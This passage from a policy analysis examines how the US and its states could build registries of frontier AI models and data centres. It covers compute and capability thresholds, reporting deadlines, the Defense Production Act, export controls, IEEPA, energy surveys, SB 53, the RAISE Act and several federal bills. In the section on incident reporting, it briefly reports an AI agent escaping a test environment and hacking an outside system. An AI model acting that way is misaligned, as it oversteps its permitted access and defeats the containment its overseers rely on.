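Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the registry's purpose. Officials who want to follow the few most advanced developers should raise it as the frontier moves, which is how Belfield expects compute thresholds to work. If they want to find every model with a particular dangerous ability, they should lower it as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but the department could only raise them. A 2025 bill was even less flexible. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Legislators may reasonably want to stop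 an agency from expanding its own reach, but a threshold that can only rise is poorly suited to early warning.

Training compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Shortly after the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly would have fallen outside the bill. They say developers once used about 1% of training compute after the initial training, and that by 2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20%. California and the FRONTIER Act address this part of the problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

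A training-compute threshold doesn't count inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers. The same model often does better with more inference compute, so its abilities can grow after its registry entry is complete. Facility thresholds are less affected by this problem because they measure how much computing a site can do, whatever the site uses it for.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose Halden's large model, with 100 billion active parameters, generates 10 trillion tokens, and Halden uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Even if the law also counts the compute used to generate the tokens, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, the total is only 3.8 × 10^24, less than half of the EU's threshold. A drafter could add the large model's own training compute,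 but then almost any model trained on a frontier model's text might have to be registered.

Reporting rules are also hard to apply to openly available models, which others can modify. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and spends 10^22 more to give it new skills. The BIS draft would not have covered the startup's work. The modified model appears to exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold, because the count includes the original training, but only large developers have to register. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping variants into families and requiring a full new entry only when, for example, a version is 20% larger than the largest one already registered. This is a sensible way to limit paperwork, since GPT-3 alone has at least fifty variants. But a variant can behave very differently from the rest of its family without being much larger, and the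 family's entry would not show the difference.

These failures matter less for a registry than for stricter regulation, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold only has to fill in an unnecessary form. Belfield stresses that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but often learns what a model can do only after training or even release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws have to use proxies, but argue that compute is becoming a worse one. They are right about early warning in particular, where missing a model does more harm than registering a harmless one.

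### Using capabilities as the test

Warner's U.S. Senate bill on AI models bases coverage on capability rather than compute. It covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose serious risks. A distilled model with a dangerous skill would count, however little compute went into it. A large group of small models working together would also count, a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute thresholds miss.

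The wording is very broad, though. Biden's order referred to models that "could be easily modified" in this way, but this definition omits "easily". It could therefore cover almost any capable open model, because someone with enough data and chips could retrain it. Warner's bill would have a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board develop evaluations to decide which capabilities qualify, and reassess them periodically. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to establish the registry within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the board would not have to meet until day 120, so Halden might have to register before anyone had told it which capabilities qualify.

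A developer could contest the need to register, and King & Spalding advises companies to prepare documents justifying their decisions about whether a model is covered. Much of the initial judgment would still fall to the developer, which has the most to gain from deciding that its model isn't covered.

Legal duties triggered by dangerous test results create worse incentives for testing, because they give developers a reason not to look for such results. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "quite perverse", since the public depends on these companies to investigate their own models. They also object that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and argue that a registry should help settle those questions instead of depending on the answers. McKernon and colleagues would prefer to use capability tests eventually, but in 2024 they considered the available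 ones inadequate.

A legislature could avoid most of the incentive problem by requiring every developer above a modest compute threshold to run specified tests, then using the results to determine how much more each developer must report. A company could still test half-heartedly, but it could not avoid the registry by skipping the tests.

### Using the size of the developer

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a developer qualifies if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, to change much more slowly than the models. They also think non-specialist legislators will find budgets easier to follow than training methods. The approach spares startups and covers risks not tied to any one model, such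 as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

The FRONTIER Act combines this idea with compute. A developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations has to register only if, together with its affiliates, it also meets the revenue and spending tests. The affiliates clause stops Halden from avoiding registration by splitting into smaller companies. But the revenue test is a mistake if the purpose is early warning. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, built a frontier model and sold nothing would not have to register, even though officials would have more reason than usual to ask what it was doing.

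A more general weakness of spending thresholds is that they rely on dangerous models being expensive to build. That was a fair assumption for the first model with a given ability, but it is much less safe for the tenth, or for a small company that adapts someone else's model. A size threshold also doesn't establish which models a covered company should report. Halden, for example, may run hundreds of models, including spam filters, so it needs a second rule to identify the ones that matter.

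A registry of frontier developers should probably use company size to decide who files and a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models they list, without a revenue test. A separate rule like the 10^23 threshold for biological models could cover dangerous specialist models from companies of any size. For facilities, cluster speed is the better measure for finding where large training runs can happen, and megawatts are better for planning the grid.

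### When the report is due

Requiring notice before training suits a registry meant to give early warning, because officials can check the security of the training site before there is a finished model to steal. Biden's order covered planned as well as ongoing work, and BIS would have required companies to report four times a year on any such work they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer.

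A developer filing an early notice doesn't know much about the model yet. McKernon and colleagues note that it can't report the model's capabilities or the final amount of fine-tuning, and that many models, including some of the original GPT-3 family, never reach the public. An early notice should therefore contain little more than the company's name, the site, the planned compute and the security measures.

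By the time of release, the developer can describe a finished product. McKernon and colleagues and Warner's model bill both set the reporting deadline at release. This works well for finding who is responsible after harm, because the developer is on record before customers can use the model. Warner's bill would also give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release, while a June 2026 executive order lets companies voluntarily provide access up to 30 days before. King & Spalding observe that the bill doesn't provide for tests that take longer than 21 days.

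Regular reports keep the government's general knowledge current. McKernon and colleagues prefer reports twice a year, because they think quarterly filing would burden developers without revealing much more about safety, and annual entries would be stale before the next update. The FRONTIER Act calls for annual registration, with earlier updates when important facts change, and normally for quarterly summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. On their own, periodic reports about past activity are a poor way to catch training runs, because a cluster at the 10^20 threshold can finish a 10^26 run in a month, and the run could fit between two quarterly filings. The BIS draft partly avoided this problem by covering planned activity. It also required companies that stopped reportable activity to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that they had nothing new to report.

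Warner's bill would require data centers to submit estimates of their water and power use 180 days before opening, which is late for planning a power line but useful to a local utility. Once open, they would report by December 31 on the previous calendar year, so figures for January 2027 might not arrive until the end of 2028. That delay is tolerable for statistics, but an export control officer would need to know within days that Corrie had a new tenant, and the bill would never require Corrie to name its tenants.

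## Using powers the US government already has

A reporting threshold or deadline binds a company only if a law lets officials demand the report. A president can order federal employees to gather information about AI, but that order alone doesn't oblige Halden AI to give them any. Agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, so officials need to cite a statute that lets them require Halden to report.

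The Supreme Court enforced this principle in 1952, during the Korean War, after President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over steel mills and prevent a strike. The Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure. The same principle applies to much milder orders. Without a statute, officials can ask for voluntary reports or make reporting a condition of a government contract, but they can't punish a company that simply refuses.

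Congress can take years to pass a new law, so officials usually look for authority in existing laws first. Four could plausibly support an AI registry: the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, export-control law, the emergency law behind most economic sanctions, and the law on energy surveys. Congress didn't write any of them to create a record of AI models, and each covers only part of what a registry would need.

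### What section 705 of the DPA allows

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Title I covers priority orders, and officials threatened to use it against an AI developer in 2026. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies. To run these programs, the president may use Section 705 to demand information and regular reports from any person, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act. Presidents have delegated this power to several agencies, including the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it.

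Willful refusal to comply is a crime, with maximum penalties of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. A company that spends $1 billion a year spends $10,000 about every five minutes. The people who sign the forms will worry more about prison. A company that ignores a subpoena can also face a court order and then punishment for contempt.

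Section 705 also limits officials slightly. The president must issue regulations to ensure that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before starting it, and that no other responsible agency already has adequate data. The Act keeps most of the answers confidential.

The Act's reach depends largely on its definition of national defense, which includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. A data center that runs hospital or banking systems could qualify as critical infrastructure even if it does no work for the armed forces.

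Recent presidents have used the Act broadly. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Trump administration used it in October to put $42 million toward a gas pipeline that New York officials oppose, after setting aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. To justify such spending, Trump formally determined that natural gas capacity was critical to defense operations, and that transformers and transmission lines were essential to the national defense. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow objects that administrations of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." But that definition is in force, and it applies to section 705 as well as to subsidies. If transmission lines are essential to the national defense, a government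 lawyer can make a similar argument about the largest data centers that draw power from them.

BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys. It chooses an industry, sends companies a questionnaire, and writes an assessment of whether that industry can meet defense needs. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers about what is holding back 3D printing in defense production. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that the bureau assessed the AI industry this way in 1994. Each survey ends when officials finish the assessment, and companies don't have to update their answers afterward, so the answers can't serve as a registry for long.

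### The attempt to use it for AI

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, relied on the DPA and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from two groups. Companies developing, or intending to develop, very large "dual-use foundation models" would report on their training activities, who held the model weights, how the companies protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Anyone with a sufficiently large computing cluster would report its existence, location and total computing power. Unlike in the usual survey, developers would have to report on an ongoing basis.

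In January 2024, BIS sent selected AI companies a survey that asked for much of the same information. Because it was a one-time request, it legally resembled the bureau's earlier work.

The proposed rule of September 2024 would have made the duty permanent. Companies would have reported each quarter on work planned for the next six months, then answered BIS's questions within 30 days and any requests for clarification within 7. The questions had to cover red-team results and the security of model weights, but "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so Halden would have known its deadlines but not what BIS would ask. BIS could have changed the questions as the technology changed, which is useful when officials don't yet know what they need to find out. But this flexibility also weakened the purpose limits that a good registry law should contain.

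Some companies that would have had to report sent comments. Anthropic asked for reporting twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked for standardized questions about national security and a limit on how the government could use the information. Neither objected to compulsory reporting itself, and Bullock found no leading developer that did.

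Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, though he said a new administration might scrap the plan. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but didn't change section 705. A later president could therefore give the same instruction again without asking Congress, as long as the section was still in force. But a registry created this way is also easy to abolish. A company deciding whether to build a reporting system, or an agency deciding whether to hire specialists to read the reports, would have to consider that the registry might end after the next election.

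### Was this a lawful use of the DPA?

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, told BIS that the DPA is an emergency statute and that officials shouldn't use it in ordinary times for purposes that have no direct connection to defense production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern when he signed an extension of the Act in 1992. He said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

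Bullock thinks the critics have a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one, because nothing in the Act requires surveys to end or limits the Act as a whole to increasing defense production. He quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge who studied the DPA in 2021 as a tool for governing AI. Baker predicted that using section 705 on AI companies would be controversial, but concluded that it "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong." Bullock adds that presidents of both parties have used the Act well beyond the arms industry for decades, including to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to block deals that would have given Chinese companies stakes in American chipmakers.

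Those examples show that presidents have long read the Act broadly, but in both cases they used other parts of it, so neither is a precedent for permanent reporting under section 705. Bullock is right, though, that the Act isn't only for emergencies. Section 705 doesn't mention an emergency, and BIS routinely sends out surveys without one. The House bill would let presidents use their Title I priority powers only after a declared emergency or disaster, a condition its sponsors would hardly need to add if the whole Act already contained it.

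A better objection, at least to a safety registry, starts from the requirement that the information help to administer the DPA. BIS gave two main reasons for wanting the information. The first was that the armed forces might soon depend on these models in military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know whether to stimulate their development. That reason is sound, because Title III exists to pay for expanding production, and officials can't sensibly decide whether to subsidize American computing clusters without knowing how many there are.

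The second reason was to ensure that the models work safely and reliably. This fits the DPA when the military is the customer, since an unreliable model is a bad defense product. It fits less well if the concern is that a criminal could use Halden's model to make a pathogen. Protecting the public from such a weapon may well count as homeland security, and therefore national defense, but the DPA gives the president no power to set safety standards for AI models. Officials would have to explain which DPA program the test results were helping them run. They could probably find one, for example by saying that the results would guide purchases of secure computing equipment. A judge might accept that explanation or see it as a pretext, depending on the questionnaire as a whole.

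The open-ended questions raise a similar difficulty. If officials must define the scope of an inquiry before they start, a rule that lets them ask about anything later may not meet that requirement. BIS could have reduced this risk by publishing each new set of questions with an explanation of its purpose.

### What two Supreme Court doctrines would change

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. Judges applying it are especially suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute, and they could see a permanent AI reporting system based on a law from 1950 as an example.

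The government would have two good answers. Congress explicitly authorized compulsory reports from any person, and the burden was small because the rule would have covered few companies and only required them to answer questions. A challenger would reply that the political significance of AI matters more than the size of the reporting burden, and that reporting was the first step toward controlling the industry. That reply would be much stronger against a rule that stopped unregistered companies from training models. A president who wants to rely on section 705 should therefore ask only for information, because adding even a modest power to halt a model would put the whole scheme at greater risk.

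*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. BIS would have to show more than that its reading of "national defense" was reasonable, although the length of the statutory definition would help it. The decision changes less where Congress has deliberately left a choice to the executive branch. The Court gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency some flexibility, and section 705 uses that word, followed by "in his discretion". A judge would therefore probably look closely at whether the reports were related to the Act, and then let officials largely decide how often to ask for them.

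No court ever ruled on any of this. Bullock notes that any challenger would probably have had to be a developer covered by the rule, and those developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. A smaller developer or a cloud company might be less willing to comply and could also raise constitutional objections. Section 705 probably supports requiring regular, confidential reports about large training runs and clusters, if officials tie their questions to defense needs. It is a much weaker basis for collecting developers' addresses so that injured people can sue them.

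### An Act that expires on December 11, 2026

Most of the DPA expires on a date set by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

Since then, Congress has extended the Act for short periods, first to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law moved the expiry date again, to December 11. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House cleared the measure 370 to 48 and that it became law on September 2. On December 5, the Act had six days left. The House bill would extend it until September 30, 2031. That bill left committee in April on a 41 to 0 vote, but in August it still had no companion in the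 Senate.

Section 705 would expire along with most of the Act. Only four provisions have no expiry date, including those on foreign investment reviews and voluntary agreements with industry. However, section 705 entitles the president to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could cite those words to finish an investigation it had already begun. They would be a poor basis for a new registry, since the information would still have to help administer the Act and most of the Act's programs would have ended.

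Congress has revived the DPA after every lapse so far and will probably do so again, but a registry needs current entries. If the Act lapsed the week Halden's quarterly report was due, the company's lawyers would have a decent argument for waiting, and officials might not learn about a training run until it was over.

### Export controls and the November 2026 rule

Export-control law is sturdier because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date and willful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can require licenses, records and reports for sensitive goods and technology, but these powers cover only exports, shipments between foreign countries, and changes of user or use within a foreign country. If Corrie Hosting buys chips in the United States, installs them in Ohio and rents them to Halden, it hasn't exported anything.

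BIS can learn a great deal about data centers outside the United States because it can require information as a condition of approving chip exports to them. In 2024 it created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. An operator might have to let American officials inspect the site and promise to limit the computing power it supplies to certain customers, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg adds that the program could include reporting requirements specific to data centers, and that BIS would publish the name and location of each approved site in its regulations. The program was in effect a small public register of facilities, which owners joined to get chips more easily.

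A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It targets companies that can't import advanced American chips but can rent them in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips are going to a data center that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a foreign data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a license. Centers that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027 to get one. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

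Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is low. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 chips, which need around 1 MW. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The 2023 order's threshold for clusters was more than 100 times higher. BIS also counts linked data centers that share work as one system, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings.

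Besides licensing, the rule contains a duty to report. Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion to other countries is too high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need that license if they meet certain reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting. If Corrie opened a site in Malaysia, its supplier would have to report the shipment. BIS would learn from the report that the chips were there, but not what Corrie's tenants later trained on them.

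The more valuable information may stay with the companies. Exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the restricted countries. An operator that takes this seriously will have a file on each large tenant, with information that satellite images and building permits do not provide. BIS can ask for these files when it investigates a violation, but it does not routinely receive all of them.

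Export law can also cover models. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models that their developers had not released openly. BIS never enforced this control, and the November rule formally rescinded it. Nothing in the 2018 Act would prevent the bureau from trying again. Officials would then learn from license applications which models were going where, but they wouldn't learn about a model that Halden kept in Ohio.

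### Emergency powers and cloud customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block or regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Act also expressly allows the president to require people to keep records of these transactions and report on them under oath. Violating the Act carries criminal penalties as heavy as those for export violations.

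On January 19, 2021, President Trump used IEEPA to address foreign hackers who rent American servers. In Executive Order 13984, he directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, similar to the "know your customer" rules banks have followed for years. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement that cloud providers report when a foreigner used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

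The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. Suppose a startup from Singapore rents Corrie's chips as a cloud service. Corrie would have had to verify and record the customer's identity, using written procedures that it certified to the department every year. If Corrie knew that the startup was training a model of the specified kind, it would have had to report this within 15 days, giving the customer's details, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make similar checks.

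This record would have been very useful to an official matching AI models with data centers, because the company running the chips would have named the customer. But it would have covered only foreign customers. If Halden, an American company, had rented the same chips for the same work, Corrie would have had nothing to report. Corrie would still have had to question Halden to confirm that it was American, so domestic customers would have borne some of the burden without appearing in the government's records.

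Repealing Biden's order removed the instruction about AI training but left Trump's order on identity checks in place. An administration could revive the AI reports with a new order under IEEPA, though it would have to renew the underlying emergency every year.

A bolder president might try to cover Halden as well, arguing that a Canadian shareholder or customers in France give foreigners an interest in its business. That reading would cover almost every large company. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, the Supreme Court refused to stretch IEEPA to cover tariffs, holding that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose them. The legal case for requiring reports is stronger because the Act mentions reporting. But judges would probably see that a law about foreign threats is poorly suited to creating a general register of American developers.

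### Energy surveys

The government already has nearly all the legal authority it needs to compel reporting on electricity use. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires owners and operators of facilities engaged in energy supply or "major energy consumption" to provide the data that the government requests for the Act's purposes. The EIA now exercises this authority and can impose a penalty for each day that a company fails to answer a compulsory survey.

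Corrie's 25 MW site, running constantly, would use as much electricity in a year as about 20,000 average American homes. Its owner would find it hard to argue that this isn't major energy consumption. The owner of a 1 MW site, the smallest that the EIA proposed to survey in November, would have a better case, since that site would use as much as about 800 homes.

The Energy Information Administration has some discretion over which of its surveys are compulsory. Manufacturers must answer its survey of energy use in factories, but owners of offices and shops can decline the equivalent survey of commercial buildings. The agency could probably require data centers to answer surveys too, without a new law.

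The EIA would have to follow the right procedure, though. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people usually has to invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office. In January 2024, the EIA got emergency approval to skip the normal comment period and ordered 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report their electricity use. An industry group and one of the companies sued in Texas, and in February a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the agency probably hadn't shown a real emergency. Within days, the EIA dropped the survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had already received, and promised to start again with a normal comment period.

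The agency lost over its haste, not over whether it could ask such companies for data, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a register of data centers' energy use. But the 1974 Act limits what the EIA can ask. It can ask about power demand, backup generators and cooling, which all affect energy use, and it might justify asking how much of a site's load comes from AI chips. It could not plausibly justify asking Corrie for its tenants' red-team results.

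None of the four laws lets the government bar an American company from running its own model in the United States for failing to register. They support various reporting duties and, outside the United States, licenses, but Congress would have to pass a new law to make registration a condition of operating.

| Power | What it could support | What it could not support | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
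| DPA section 705 | Regular, confidential reports on large training runs, clusters and security, if officials tie them to defense needs | A public list of developers, or a ban on unregistered models | December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |
| Export-control law | Records of advanced chips abroad, and licenses for data centers serving restricted customers; controls on exporting model weights, if BIS restores them | Reports on chips and models that stay in the United States with American users | No expiry date |
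| IEEPA | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on their large training runs | A general register of American developers | When the declared emergency ends; the president must renew it every year |
| Energy survey law | Compulsory reports on the location, power demand and equipment of large data centers | Reports on models' capabilities or test results | No expiry date |

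## Writing the duty into a new US law

New York has already passed a law that does what those four statutes can't. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it can build, release or run a frontier model even partly in the state, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Halden AI trains its model in Ohio, but it would still have to file before selling access to New Yorkers if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

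The statement goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Halden would give its trading names, its addresses and three contacts. If it is a private company, it would also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner. Halden would renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts changed, and pay a share of the office's running costs.

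The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but it won't approve models. The list won't name models either, because the statement describes the company, and Halden could release five models on one filing. The list will help people find out who is responsible for a model, but it will give officials almost no early warning of danger.

After a hearing, a company that hasn't filed faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. The section doesn't let the office halt an unregistered model, though the state's attorney general might seek a court order under an older law against persistent illegality in business.

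### What developers report to the states

The filing rule is one section of New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Its changes brought the act closer to California's SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates reporting duties but requires no such filing and sets up no registry.

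Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and every frontier developer to publish a short report on each new model. Officials also receive confidential reports. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and all frontier developers report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours. In both states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

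The risk summaries are normally due every three months. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York's office must agree to any change. Both states exempt the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, but New York's exemption may contain a drafting error. It covers risk reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators intended, but a journalist seeking the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them.

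New York's act also has a gap in its penalties, because it requires every frontier developer to report incidents but fines only large ones for failing to report them.

The bigger weakness is the definition of an incident, which is the same in both states. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies stole Halden's entire model and nobody was hurt, Halden wouldn't have to report it. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked an outside system. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers narrowing the law a mistake.

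Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, published in November, include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, mandatory outside testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them.

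California went from a reporting law to a proposal for shutdown powers in under 14 months, which gives some support to critics who expect reporting to lead to control. But the hacking incidents probably contributed more to this than SB 53 did, since the law hadn't required companies to report them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments depend on the states collecting the important evidence, but the incident definition currently excludes much of it.

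Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law based on the other two. Developers there will also file disclosure statements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

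### Registering developers nationally

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply New York's filing rule nationwide in nearly the same words. Developers would renew their statements every year instead of every two, and the penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day. The same section also sets a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for any violation of its rules, including registration. A court would have to decide which penalty applied to a missing statement, and would probably choose the $10,000 one because it is more specific.

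The bill also fixes most of the incident problem. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four types of incident require no actual harm. Halden would have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a cabinet secretary to set capability or other thresholds by regulation and designate the developers they cover. A designated company would at least know that it had to report, and officials could update the list without waiting for Congress. But an administration could also add or remove companies more easily, so the regulations would need clear criteria.

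### Warner's registry of models

Senator Warner's Secure AI Act is the only one of these measures that would register each model. The bill would require a provider to register a frontier model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. Halden would probably not have to register a model it used only internally.

The bill doesn't specify what an entry must contain. It requires NIST to write procedures for registering a model, contesting the need to register and removing an entry. Providers must be able to attest that they submitted the model to a government test-bed. NIST could also make rules for "such other purposes the Director deems necessary". The agency could therefore ask for only a name and a release date, or for everything on McKernon and colleagues' form.

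The bill doesn't make clear whether the public could read the registry. It calls for "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public", where "available to the public" could describe either the registry or the models. King & Spalding and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, both take it to mean a public registry. Sponsors could clarify this by adding a sentence.

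The bill is much more specific about the National Security Agency (NSA). At least 21 days before release, Halden would have to give the agency's AI security center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA could then test the model much more thoroughly than a customer could. If the agency kept copies, it would hold the most valuable files of every frontier developer, making it an even more attractive target for spies. The access clause doesn't specify how long the agency may keep the weights or what else it may use them for.

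The NSA would send Halden security guidance, but it couldn't block a release, and Halden could ignore the guidance. King & Spalding calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." The test-bed would also let operators of critical infrastructure try models early, so a power company could check whether a new model could break into its control systems before criminals had access to the model.

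A company that didn't give the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that the model was available without the agency's guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. Surprisingly for a bill that creates a registry, it states no fine for failing to register. The Attorney General could enforce the whole section, perhaps by asking for a court order, but the only violations NIST would have to refer are those of the access rule.

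| Law or bill | Who reports what | To whom | What becomes public | Penalty | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers: internal risk summaries. All frontier developers: incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized totals | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, reports | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized totals | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
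| New York's RAISE Act, filing | Large developers: identity, owners, contacts | Same office | List of filers | $1,000 a day | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers: identity, owners, contacts, internal risk summaries. All frontier developers: incidents | Commerce Department | List of filers, anonymized totals | $10,000 a day for a missing statement; up to $1 million a day for other violations | Introduced |
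| Secure AI Act | Providers: an entry for each model, and access to it | NIST; NSA for access | Probably the registry | None stated for registration; at least $100,000 a day for access | Introduced |

Senator Mark Warner's package also includes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted AI agents that act for consumers, according to his office (2026). The registry would help these agents get access to major online platforms, so it has little to do with finding frontier models.

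### Three bills on data centers

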